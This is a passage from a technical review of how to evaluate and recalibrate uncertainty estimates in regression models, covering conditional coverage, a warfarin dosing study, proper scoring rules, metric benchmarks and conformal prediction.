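The more groups researchers check, the more failures they will find by chance. Suppose all intervals have exactly 90% coverage and a test set contains 20 groups of 50 patients. The groups' observed coverage would still differ from 90% by over 3 percentage points on average, and observed coverage in the worst group would average about 81% to 82%. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize searches for the slice of the data with the lowest coverage, because these searches exaggerate the shortfall when there are too few cases.

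They propose training a classifier to predict, from a patient's features, whether the interval will contain the outcome. If coverage is 90% for every patient, no classifier can beat always predicting 0.9 under a proper scoring rule. If one does, conditional coverage fails. In the dose example with a single interval width, always predicting 0.9 gives a mean squared error of 0.09. A classifier that predicts 1 for the easy patients and 0.8 for the hard ones gets 0.08. The difference of 0.01 is the average squared gap between each group's actual coverage and the nominal 90%.

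The classifier has to make these predictions for cases it was not trained on, because otherwise it could do well by memorizing the misses. Apart from sampling error, its advantage is then a lower bound on the true failure, since a better classifier might find more. An advantage near zero is weak evidence that all patients have the right coverage, because the classifier may have been poor or the test set too small.

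### The warfarin study

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too high a dose can cause major bleeding, and the right dose varies about tenfold between patients. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) predicted the stable weekly dose from clinical and genetic data on 6,037 patients, with 1,207 reserved for testing.

The researchers' 90% intervals from an ensemble of five neural networks covered only 24.9% of the doses (95% confidence interval 22.5% to 27.4%). The interval widths came only from the disagreement between the networks. If the errors were normal, the intervals were about five times too narrow. The researchers put it at roughly four times, but coverage does not shrink in proportion to width.

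Conformal intervals covered 89.8% of the doses, almost exactly the nominal level. The table shows coverage by patients' self-reported race for eight of the labels in the data. It also includes NGBoost, a method based on decision trees that predicts a separate distribution for each patient.

| Label | Test patients | Conformal coverage | 95% confidence interval | NGBoost coverage | NGBoost width (mg) |
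|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 5 | 60.0% | 15–95% | not reported | 43.1 |
| African-American | 24 | 62.5% | 41–81% | 79.2% | 49.1 |
| Black or African American | 52 | 69.2% | 55–81% | 86.5% | 46.7 |
| Black | 73 | 82.2% | 72–90% | 90.4% | 47.2 |
| Caucasian | 124 | 86.3% | 79–92% | 86.3% | 37.6 |
| White | 493 | 91.3% | 88–94% | 89.7% | 37.7 |
| Japanese | 170 | 95.9% | 92–98% | not reported | 26.7 |
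| Korean | 53 | 96.2% | 87–99.5% | not reported | 26.8 |

The group of five provides almost no evidence about coverage. Three of the five intervals contained the right dose, and if actual coverage were 90%, a result at least this bad would occur about 8% of the time. Twenty-four patients are enough to establish undercoverage, since at 90% coverage the probability that 15 or fewer intervals would contain the right dose is about 3 in 10,000. They are not enough to establish its size, which could be anything from slight undercoverage to misses for more than half the patients. After correction for the number of groups tested, Barmandah and colleagues found significant undercoverage for "African-American" and "Black or African American", but not for "Black".

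The four labels probably describe much the same population, so testing them separately wastes information. Across all four, the prediction intervals contained the right dose for 114 of 154 patients, or 74% (Wilson interval 67% to 80%), compared with about 92% of all other test patients. The intervals therefore missed about three times as often for Black patients as for everyone else.

A second set of 1,780 patients from the same consortium gives weaker evidence. Coverage was 87.8% for its 74 Black test patients, which is consistent with true coverage of either 90% or 79%. The paper calls this set a subset in one place and independent in another, so it may not be a separate test.

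The conformal intervals were between 37.6 and 38.1 mg wide on average in every group, much like the single width in the dose example, but the errors were larger for Black patients. When Barmandah and colleagues left each label out of training in turn, the average error was 12.0 mg for "Black", 9.4 mg for "White" and 5.8 mg for "Korean". They write that their models predict doses for Black patients about as well as for others, but they found only that leaving out the patients labelled "Black" during training did not make predictions for them worse. With nearly the same width for everyone, coverage had to be uneven. The intervals were probably too wide for Han Chinese patients, since they contained the right dose for all 45 in the test set.

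One likely reason for the larger errors is that the genetic data omit several variants that occur mainly in people of African ancestry and lower the dose they need. Barmandah and colleagues cite a study in which a standard dosing formula overestimated the dose for carriers of such variants by a median of 2.2 mg a day. That is about 15 mg a week, which is most of the 19 mg that a conformal interval extends on each side of the predicted dose.

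NGBoost had nearly the same overall coverage, 89.0%, but its intervals were wider for Black patients and narrower for Japanese and Korean patients. For the three larger Black labels combined, coverage rose from 74% to 87%. The wider intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they do not make the dose easier to choose. Barmandah and colleagues conclude that closing the gap would require new genetic testing rather than a different algorithm.

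## Scores that combine accuracy, width and coverage, and why measures disagree

Coverage alone rewards wide intervals, and reporting the average width next to it often leaves a comparison open. Suppose one network's 90% intervals cover 92% of patients' drug doses and are 40 mg wide, while another's cover 89% and are 35 mg wide. Neither is clearly better. The interval score puts width and misses on one scale. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, it is

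(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the outcome lies inside. Lower scores are better. At the 90% level α is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20. If the outcome is 22, an interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, while one from 5 to 25 scores only its width, 20. If the outcome is 18, the scores are 10 and 20, and the narrow interval wins.

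The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses for the interval's two ends. At the 90% level, a forecaster therefore minimizes the expected score by reporting the true 5% and 95% quantiles.

In the earlier example with easy and hard patients, three sets of dose intervals each covered 90% of patients overall. Their expected interval scores, where lower is better, are 35 for the set with a single width, 26 for the set that is narrowest on average and 25 for the set with 90% coverage in each half. The best score therefore goes to the set that covers the hard patients adequately, even though another set is narrower on average.

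In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) found the same pattern in a simulated time series whose noise varies from step to step. They computed 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
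| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest intervals shrink to a single point at the noisiest steps, because covering those steps would take too much width. These intervals would still look best if judged by coverage and average width.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A scoring rule assigns a number S(F, y) to a forecast distribution F and an outcome y. If lower is better, the rule is proper when

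E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for all F and G, where Y follows G.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a distribution G cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than G. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The interval score for a central 90% interval depends only on the 5% and 95% quantiles, so a forecast that gets both right scores as well as the true distribution, even if its shape between them is wrong.

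Rules that look sensible can fail this test. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one that adds the squared error to the stated variance, (y − μ)² + σ². It penalizes both inaccuracy and wide distributions, but the stated variance affects only the second term, so a forecaster gets the best score by stating zero variance.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

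CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt.

At each threshold t, the forecast gives a probability that the outcome will be at most t, and the integral adds up the squared errors of all these probabilities. For a normal distribution with z = (y − μ)/σ, it has a closed form:

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Gneiting and Raftery print this with the opposite sign because they treat scores as rewards. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* prints their version but calls lower values better, which would make the largest errors look best. Its results come from a software library, so this is probably only a misprint.

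The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error for a forecast without uncertainty, so researchers can use it to compare a network that outputs a distribution with one that outputs a single number.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL), the loss that many of these networks minimize in training, can also serve as a test score. The NLL and the CRPS are both strictly proper under mild conditions, but the NLL penalizes large errors much more heavily. Suppose a network predicts a child's bone age with a stated standard deviation of 5 months. If its error grows from 30 to 60 months, the CRPS roughly doubles, from 27 to 57 months, while the NLL, including its constant ½ log(2π), rises from 20.5 to 74.5. A hospital arguably wants a severe penalty for confident mistakes, but with such a penalty one mislabelled X-ray can decide a comparison between networks. *Evaluation of Predictive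 Uncertainty*, part of the documentation for the Lightning UQ Box software library, lists this emphasis on the tails as a drawback.

A forecaster can also exploit the NLL when outcomes take a limited set of values. The NLL uses only the density at the exact outcome, so placing tall, thin spikes on those values can earn a good score. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a forecasting competition in 2005. The same trick would work for bone ages that doctors read off an atlas in coarse steps. It does not work with the CRPS, because a very thin spike barely changes the cumulative distribution unless it holds substantial probability.

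### Three networks, three rankings

The table shows expected results for three invented bone-age networks with unbiased, normally distributed errors. Each network outputs the same standard deviation for every child.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of errors (months) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Stated standard deviation (months) | 6.0 | 4.35 | 8.0 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 78% | 90% |
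| ENCE | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90% interval score | 24.8 | 26.5 | 33.0 |
| NLL | 3.21 | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| CRPS (months) | 3.39 | 3.33 | 4.51 |

Coverage and ENCE rate A and C as equally good and B as bad. The interval score and the NLL rank A best and C worst. The CRPS ranks B best, although B's 90% intervals miss more than twice as often as they should. The rankings differ because the measures weight accuracy and calibration differently, and B's errors are 3% smaller than A's.

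B can win because proper scores are flat near their optimum. Small mistakes in the stated standard deviation hardly change the expected score, since the slope there is zero. If a standard deviation is too small by a factor c, the expected NLL rises by

log c + 1/(2c²) − ½,

which is only 0.012 for c = 0.9. The expected CRPS rises by 0.3%. Yet the coverage of 90% intervals falls to 86%, so almost 40% more patients than promised have an outcome outside their interval. A good CRPS or NLL is therefore weak evidence that a network's intervals have the right coverage.

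### The coverage width-based criterion

Engineers often use another combined measure, the coverage width-based criterion or CWC. Let W be the average interval width divided by the range of the outcomes, P the observed coverage and λ the nominal level. Then

CWC = W if P ≥ λ, and CWC = W × (1 + exp(η(λ − P))) if P < λ.

A lower score is better. The user chooses η, which sets how steeply the penalty grows. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) still uses the criterion and gives 50 to 100 as typical values of η.

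The CWC penalty jumps when coverage falls below the nominal level λ. With η = 50 and 1,000 test cases, a network whose 95% intervals contain 950 outcomes has a CWC of W, but if the intervals contained 949, its CWC would be 2.05 × W. A perfectly calibrated network's coverage falls below the nominal level about half the time, so chance alone can double its score.

The three intervals in the simulated time series show how this affects a ranking. Without the common division by the range, the CWC is 4.0 for the true quantiles, 5.5 for the constant interval and 7.6 for the narrowest. The narrowest comes last because its coverage of 94.98% is just below the 95% target. About 20 more hits in 100,000 forecasts would have reduced its CWC to 3.8 and put it first, while barely changing its interval score.

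An interval of zero width always has a CWC of zero, the best possible value, whatever its coverage. A network that outputs a single number and no uncertainty would therefore get a perfect score. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) prevents this by adding a small constant to the width, but that constant is another parameter to set.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, challenged the use of the CWC in wind power forecasting. Two of its developers replied in Khosravi and Nahavandi's (2014) *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls the interval score better suited to evaluating intervals, because its penalty depends on how far outside the interval an outcome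 falls. The CWC, by contrast, treats a 1 mg miss the same as a 50 mg miss.

### Thirteen measures on 26 datasets

Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend the CWC and ENCE as the most dependable measures. Their benchmark covers 13 measures, 16 real datasets with 164 to 34,941 cases, and 10 noise-free synthetic datasets with 1,000 cases each. For each dataset, they trained a deep ensemble of five small networks on 70% of the cases and tested it on the rest. They then used each measure to rank the datasets from the best ensemble to the worst, and computed rank correlations between these rankings.

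On the real data, most of the measures formed two clusters. One contained the NLL, CRPS, interval score, pinball loss, root-mean-square error and sharpness. The other contained two measures of the gap between nominal and observed levels, a similar measure that first groups cases by stated uncertainty, and, more loosely, ENCE. Coverage at the 95% level, the CWC and UCE fit neither cluster. Correlations between measures in different clusters ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative, and the ensemble for one dataset was among the best by the first cluster and the worst by the second. The clusters largely persisted on the synthetic data, except that ENCE tended to rank the datasets in the opposite order from most other measures.

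Wibbeke and colleagues attribute the first cluster to the theory behind proper scoring rules. A simpler explanation is that all its measures depend on the scale of the outcome. All except the NLL are in the outcome's units, and the NLL also rises with the outcome's scale. Expressing bone age in months instead of years makes the CRPS 12 times larger without changing the forecasts. Wibbeke and colleagues mention rescaling the input features but not the outcomes. If the outcomes kept their original units, datasets with large outcome values would score badly on every measure in this cluster. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only between forecasts for the same cases, and a ranking of datasets compares forecasts for different cases.

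The benchmark's next experiment avoids this problem by comparing each ensemble before and after recalibration. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the real datasets and counted only changes of more than 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. The first cluster often showed little or no change, while the second showed larger changes in both directions. A researcher who wants a recalibration method to look successful could therefore usually find a measure that improved.

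Some of these contradictions are unavoidable. Sharpness is one of the 13 measures, and correcting an overconfident network widens its predicted distributions, which makes sharpness worse. Because measures can disagree without being faulty, someone has to decide what to measure before seeing the results.

### Damage that sometimes helps

To find out which measures are right, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated predictions with known uncertainty for the 16 real datasets and then damaged them in four ways:

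| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| All standard deviations × 0.9 | The second cluster almost always detected it; proper scores generally did not |
| Standard deviations × 0.9 to 1.1 | Mixed; some measures in the second cluster improved |
| All predictions × 0.9 | The NLL got worse; the other proper scores often improved |
| Predictions × 0.9 to 1.1, standard deviations × 1.1 to 0.9 | The CWC, ENCE, UCE and NLL detected it most reliably |

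The researchers repeated the last test 100 times, again with a threshold of 3%. The CWC was the most stable, and ENCE was slightly more reliable than UCE. Detection was poorest on the two smallest datasets, which had 164 and 206 cases, and they recommend at least 500 to 1,000 cases. They prefer ENCE to the CWC because it needs no penalty parameter and tests more than one level of uncertainty.

The 3% threshold puts the proper scores at a disadvantage. Standard deviations that are 10% too small raise the expected CRPS by 0.3% and the expected score of a 95% interval by 2.2%, so either score would rise by 3% only by chance. Most of the CRPS comes from errors that no forecaster could avoid, so a serious calibration fault can raise it by only a small percentage. With 1,000 test cases in 10 bins, the same 10% understatement raises ENCE from about 6%, which is due to chance alone, to 12%, an increase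 of roughly 100%. The CWC becomes 4.5 times as large if coverage was exactly 95% before. ENCE and the CWC are more sensitive to this fault, but a percentage threshold exaggerates the difference.

Percentage changes in the NLL are meaningless because they depend on the unit of measurement. If bone-age errors have a standard deviation of 3 months, the expected NLL is 2.52 in months and 0.03 in years. The increase of 0.012 is then 0.5% in months and over a third in years, so the NLL appears to detect the fault only when age is measured in years.

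The test that multiplies predictions by 0.9 has a different problem. Wibbeke and colleagues started from each true outcome y and drew the prediction from a normal distribution around it, with standard deviation σ. With a good forecast it is the other way round, and outcomes scatter around the prediction. Predictions that scatter around the truth are too extreme on average, so pulling them in can make them more accurate. After multiplication by 0.9, the expected squared error is

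(0.1y)² + 0.81σ²,

compared with σ² before. Shrinking therefore reduces the error whenever y is within √19 σ, or about 4.4σ, of zero. With σ = 10 and y = 20, the expected squared error falls from 100 to 85. With y = 100 it rises to 181.

For a whole dataset, the same condition applies to the root-mean-square outcome and the root-mean-square σ. When outcomes range over hundreds of units, the study's formula makes the root-mean-square σ about 7% of the range. Shrinking the predictions then reduces the error if the root-mean-square outcome is below about 30% of the range, which is often true when most outcomes are close to zero and a few are large. On such datasets, the change meant to damage the predictions makes them more accurate, so a score is correct to improve. The test that scales predictions by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 does not have this flaw, because the factors average 1 and the squared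 error rises on average.

The simulation also favours measures that divide errors by stated uncertainties, because its formula for σ includes random noise and replaces negative results with a tiny positive number. In up to 16% of cases, the stated uncertainty and the error are therefore both close to zero, a share seldom seen in real networks. Multiplying such a prediction by 0.9 produces an error far larger than its stated standard deviation. This probably explains much of the success of the NLL and ENCE in the two tests that alter the predictions.

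The benchmark is good evidence that ENCE and the CWC are very sensitive to small faults, but much weaker evidence that they identify the better of two networks. The zero-width interval shows that the CWC can get this completely wrong. The abstract of the journal version limits the recommendation to the study's own "Gaussian uncertainty-based test framework".

### Rival recommendations

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, prefer the calibration score of Kuleshov and colleagues, which sums the squared gaps between nominal and observed levels. They compared it with the NLL, Spearman's rank correlation and the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), which measures how far the sparsification curve lies from its oracle. On test sets of 8 to 65,536 cases, the calibration score stabilized fastest. It also has a clear target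 of zero, whereas the best achievable NLL is usually unknown.

AUSE and NLL disagreed widely on one of their synthetic datasets. Each outcome lies near one of two curves, 0.5 + cos(2πx) or 0.5 − cos(2πx), with equal probability. A deep ensemble predicted the midpoint, 0.5, with a wide distribution. Its AUSE was 0.007, almost perfect and far better than the 0.518 of the true distribution. The midpoint is wrong by about |cos(2πx)| whichever curve the outcome is on, and the ensemble's predicted uncertainty tracked the size of this error almost exactly. But its NLL was 0.81, compared with −0.79 for the true distribution, because it gave a high probability to values that hardly ever occur.

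Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against Spearman's correlation, partly because it was close to zero in all their synthetic tests. That result cannot be right for this ensemble, because an AUSE near zero means that sorting the cases by stated uncertainty is almost the same as sorting them by error, which requires a rank correlation near 1. They report −0.04, so the calculation presumably contains a mistake. Wibbeke and colleagues left the rank correlation out of their benchmark because of this study.

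Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tested a network that estimates how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures of a stereo camera. As they added noise to real images, the network's average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels and its NLL got worse, but its calibration score improved from 0.27 to 0.17 and its AUSE from 0.16 to 0.10. Someone who looked only at the calibration score would have wrongly concluded that the network performed better on noisier images.

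Gustafsson and colleagues use the simplest measure, coverage at the 90% level, and report average interval length as a secondary measure. They argue that people who use intervals pick one level and expect that coverage on new data. Coverage is also easy to interpret in absolute terms, while measures that compare errors with uncertainties are mainly useful for comparing methods. This is a strong argument for a doctor who will see only 90% intervals, but average coverage can hide failures for particular groups. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, argue that testing by coverage or by log-likelihood has serious flaws. They propose simulations in which the true distribution is known, so that one can measure coverage separately for each input.

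These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because each measure suits a different purpose.

| Purpose | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the intervals that users will see | Coverage at their nominal level, with misses above and below counted separately | Excessive width, failures in particular groups |
| Checking the whole distribution on average | Calibration curve or its average gap | Uncertainties unrelated to the errors |
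| Checking the size of stated standard deviations | ENCE | Uncertainties that are the same for everyone |
| Choosing which cases a doctor should review | Sparsification | Uncertainties that are all too small |
| Choosing between sets of intervals | Interval score | Errors elsewhere in the distribution |
| Choosing between full distributions | CRPS, or NLL if confident mistakes are especially costly | Moderate overconfidence in an accurate network |

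A hospital choosing among the three bone-age networks would need at least two of these measures, because B has the best CRPS but its coverage is too low for safe use without correction. This is easy to fix, unlike C's larger errors. Multiplying B's standard deviations by 4/3 would bring its coverage to 90% and improve its interval score to 23.9, its NLL to 3.18 and its CRPS to 3.27, all better than A's.

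## Correcting uncertainties after training

In the last example, multiplying network B's standard deviations by 4/3 fixed its intervals. The right factor was known only because the errors were invented. For a real network, developers have to estimate the correction from a calibration set. This recalibration doesn't change the network's weights.

### One factor for every standard deviation

The simplest correction multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same number s. To find s, replace σ with sσ in the Gaussian negative log-likelihood and add up the loss over m calibration cases. With z = (y − μ)/σ, the part that depends on s is

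m log s + Σ z² / (2s²).

The derivative is zero at

s = √(Σ z² / m),

which is the root mean squared z-score. Suppose a network states standard deviations of 4, 5, 5 and 6 months for four children, and its errors are 2, −12, 8 and 15 months. The z-scores are 0.5, −2.4, 1.6 and 2.5, so s is 1.92. A fifth child with a stated standard deviation of 5 months and an error of 50 months, perhaps from a wrong label, would raise s to 4.8. Without such outliers a single factor is easy to estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, its sampling error is about 1/√(2m), or 7% with 100 calibration cases and 2% with 1,000.

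Levi and colleagues proposed this correction for networks that output a mean and a variance. Laves and colleagues extended it to the total variance from Monte Carlo dropout, which includes the variation in predictions between passes. The correction doesn't change the predictions or how they rank by uncertainty. Laves and colleagues also show that rejecting the most uncertain bone-age predictions steadily lowers the error of the rest, but the same predictions would be rejected without the correction.

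### Twelve overconfident networks

Laves and colleagues tested the factor on four medical tasks with three common image networks (ResNet-101, DenseNet-201 and EfficientNet-B4). They compared it with a more flexible correction, a small network with 16 hidden units that converts each predicted uncertainty into a new one.

The table shows averages over five runs. UCE is the average gap between squared errors and predicted variances, in percent. The implied coverage is the coverage of the uncorrected 90% intervals, estimated from the factor by assuming normally distributed errors.

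| Task (calibration images) | Network | Factor s | Implied coverage | UCE before | UCE, one factor | UCE, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells in breast tissue (600) | ResNet | 2.37 | 51% | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| | DenseNet | 1.33 | 78% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| | EfficientNet | 1.77 | 65% | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Bone age (2,000) | ResNet | 1.40 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| | DenseNet | 2.54 | 48% | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
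| | EfficientNet | 3.98 | 32% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Surgical instrument position (2,248) | ResNet | 3.50 | 36% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | DenseNet | 2.57 | 48% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | EfficientNet | 1.79 | 64% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Needle position (850) | ResNet | 2.14 | 56% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| | DenseNet | 1.26 | 81% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| | EfficientNet | 1.94 | 60% | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

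All twelve factors are above 1, so every network was overconfident. The bone-age DenseNet's factor of 2.54 is consistent with its observed coverage of about 50%. An interval of 1.645 predicted standard deviations on each side of the mean spans only 1.645/2.54 = 0.65 actual standard deviations on each side, and 48% of a normal distribution lies within that range.

Scaling improved this network's intervals considerably. Across all tasks, the corrected 99% intervals contained about 99% of the test values, but some intervals at lower levels became too wide, mainly on the smaller datasets. Heavy-tailed errors would produce this pattern. Laves and colleagues suspect that the causes are the assumption of a normal distribution and calibration sets that are too small.

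The factor did not improve UCE for two of the three instrument-tracking networks. The ResNet's UCE stayed at 0.04%, which is as large as its mean squared error, but its negative log-likelihood improved from −3.85 to −6.72. A few cases with very small predicted standard deviations probably pushed the factor up to 3.5, which was too large for the rest.

On the breast-tissue images, the smallest dataset, the flexible correction more than tripled the DenseNet's UCE. Laves and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the 600 calibration images and warn that complex corrections need care. The evidence is mixed, however. On the same test images, the flexible correction had a better negative log-likelihood than the single factor for all three networks, though sometimes only slightly, and its prediction intervals also seemed better. Reducing the number of hidden units, which should limit overfitting,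 helped only a little. With two hidden units, the correction gave every image nearly the same uncertainty.

### Adding noise instead of multiplying

Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor works for a network whose standard deviations are all too small in the same proportion. It doesn't work for an ensemble of point predictors, because if the members happen to agree on a child, the interval stays close to zero width whatever the factor. Adding a constant noise variance to every case works better for an ensemble. The added variance can't be negative, so this correction never narrows an interval.

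Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, matched the correction to what each method outputs. They compared eleven methods on 22 datasets of drug properties, such as how quickly the body clears a compound; nine of the datasets were regression tasks. Each time, they set aside about 20% of the training observations for calibration, keeping groups of chemically similar molecules together. If a method output a total standard deviation, they multiplied it by a factor. If it output only a spread, they added a noise variance. A plain neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, output no uncertainty, so they used each model's calibration errors to estimate a single standard deviation for all compounds.

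After correction, an ensemble of ten networks with dropout had the best average rank by 90% interval score, 2.67 out of 11. LightGBM followed at 3.56, which was not significantly different, even though LightGBM gave every compound in a dataset the same standard deviation. On four of the nine datasets the methods predicted logarithms, so a constant width became proportional to the prediction on the original scale. The plain neural network came last, with an average rank of 10.33. The same network with dropout left on averaged 5.67, but dropout also changes the predictions, so better interval widths may not fully explain the improvement.

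Fredsgaard and colleagues plot the interval scores before and after correction for each dataset, but their significance tests use only the corrected scores. LightGBM and the plain network had no intervals to score before correction. The rankings therefore compare complete pipelines and do not measure how much the correction contributed.

### Remapping the probabilities

Kuleshov and colleagues use their calibration curve to correct the whole distribution, not just its width. Let R(p) be the height of the curve at level p, computed on the calibration set. If the model predicts a value up to y with probability F(y), the corrected probability is R(F(y)).

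Suppose only 80 of 100 calibration outcomes fall below their stated 95% quantile. Then R(0.95) = 0.80, and the network's stated 95% quantile becomes the corrected 80% quantile. The corrected 95% quantile is higher, at the stated level that 95 of the 100 outcomes fell below, perhaps 99.9%. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never decreases, to smooth out the sampling noise.

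They tested the method on eight public datasets of 194 to 8,192 cases each and scored it by the sum of squared gaps between nominal and observed levels. For a Bayesian neural network, the score improved on all eight datasets, falling from 0.205 to 0.017 on a dataset about cars, for example. For Bayesian linear regression, it improved on six and got slightly worse on the other two, rising from 0.053 to 0.057 and from 0.073 to 0.083.

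Remapping can correct a bias as well as a wrong width. If every prediction is one stated standard deviation too low, half of the outcomes fall below the stated 84% quantile, so that value becomes the new median. However, R must be estimated at every level, and 100 calibration cases contain almost no information about a 99.5% quantile. When all forecasts are normal distributions, remapping also places a given corrected quantile the same number of stated standard deviations from the mean in every case, so it cannot make uninformative uncertainties informative.

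### Conformal prediction

Scaling and remapping work well given enough calibration data, but neither guarantees a particular coverage with a finite amount. Conformal prediction does. In its fixed-width form, the developer computes the absolute error of the prediction for each of n calibration cases and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The interval for a new case extends on each side of the prediction by the k-th smallest error, where

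k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

Here, 1 − α is the nominal level, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 91. If the 91st smallest error is 9.6 months, every child gets an interval of ±9.6 months.

The proof takes only a few lines. Put the new child's error together with the n calibration errors and assume there are no ties. If the cases are exchangeable, every ordering of the n + 1 errors is equally likely, so the new error is as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error. This happens exactly when the new error is among the k smallest of all n + 1. Therefore

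P(outcome inside the interval) = k/(n + 1),

which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). With 100 cases it is 91/101, or 90.1%. The 90th smallest error would have given only 89.1%. Ties can only raise the coverage.

The proof treats the network as fixed, so it holds however the developers trained it, provided they kept the calibration cases out of training. It does not assume normal errors or even a good network. It does require exchangeability, which fails if, say, the new patients come from a different kind of hospital. The guarantee is also only marginal, so coverage could fall below 90% in a particular group of patients. Even a network that output random numbers would get 90% coverage, but its intervals would be too wide to use.

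### Letting the width vary

The rank argument works for any score that measures how badly a prediction fits an outcome. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, divide each absolute error by the stated standard deviation before sorting. The k-th smallest ratio, q, then gives intervals of μ ± qσ. Cohen and colleagues used this method to obtain their factor of 2.40 for bone age, which for 90% intervals is equivalent to multiplying the standard deviations by 1.46. Unlike the root mean squared z-score, q barely changes with one extreme error, and each nominal level has its own q.

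Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from a network that outputs a lower and an upper quantile. The score of a calibration case is

max(lower − y, y − upper),

which is positive if the outcome lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. With an interval from 111 to 129 months, a bone age of 133 scores 4 and one of 121 scores −8. If the k-th smallest score is 3 months, every interval grows by 3 months at each end, so this one becomes 108 to 132. If it is negative, the intervals shrink.

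They compared several methods on eleven public datasets, each with 20 random splits and a 90% coverage target. The results below are for neural networks. Interval widths are relative to the average size of the outcome.

| Method | Average coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, fixed width | 89.9% | 2.16 |
| Conformal, errors scaled by their predicted size | 90.0% | 1.81 |
| Quantile regression without correction | 88.5% | 1.49 |
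| Conformalized quantile regression | 90.1% | 1.40 |

The scaled version needs an estimate of the size of the error. Romano and colleagues trained a second network to predict this from the first network's errors on the training cases, which are too small when the first network overfits. Conformalized quantile regression avoids this problem. Its intervals were narrower than the uncorrected ones, even though it required setting aside half of the training data for calibration. This may be partly because developers can tune the quantile levels for narrow intervals and rely on the later correction for coverage.

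The uncorrected networks look only slightly overconfident, with an average coverage of 88.5%, but this result depends heavily on their tuning. Romano and colleagues cite another study in which the coverage of nominal 95% intervals was sometimes well below 50%.

The correction adds the same number of months to narrow and wide intervals. If all intervals are half as wide as they should be, it makes the intervals for easy cases too wide and leaves those for hard cases too narrow. The standard version also allows most of the misses to fall on one side of the interval. Romano and colleagues' variant corrects each end separately and guarantees coverage for both, which would suit a doctor who cares only about the upper limit. This variant raised the average width from 1.40 to 1.58.

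The next table shows the effect of three corrections on faults discussed earlier, assuming a very large calibration set. The conformal column uses errors divided by predicted standard deviations.

| Fault | One factor | Remapping | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations half the right size | 90% intervals cover 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Predictions one standard deviation too low | 91%, but 41% wider than necessary | 90%, no extra width | 90%, but 39% wider than necessary |
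| Heavy-tailed errors (t distribution, 5 degrees of freedom) | 91%; 99% intervals cover 98% | 90% and 99% | 90% and 99% |
| Widths set by a coin toss | Still wrong for each child | Still wrong for each child | Still wrong for each child |

### The luck of the calibration set

The 90.1% in the proof is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. If the 100 children in that set happen to be easy cases, every later interval will be too narrow.

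Angelopoulos and Bates, crediting Vovk, give the distribution of the resulting coverage. Coverage over infinitely many new cases varies between calibration sets of size n, following a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the result for independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the distribution is Beta(91, 10). Its middle 95% runs from about 84% to 95%, and about 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. With 1,000 cases, the middle 95% runs from 88% to 92%.

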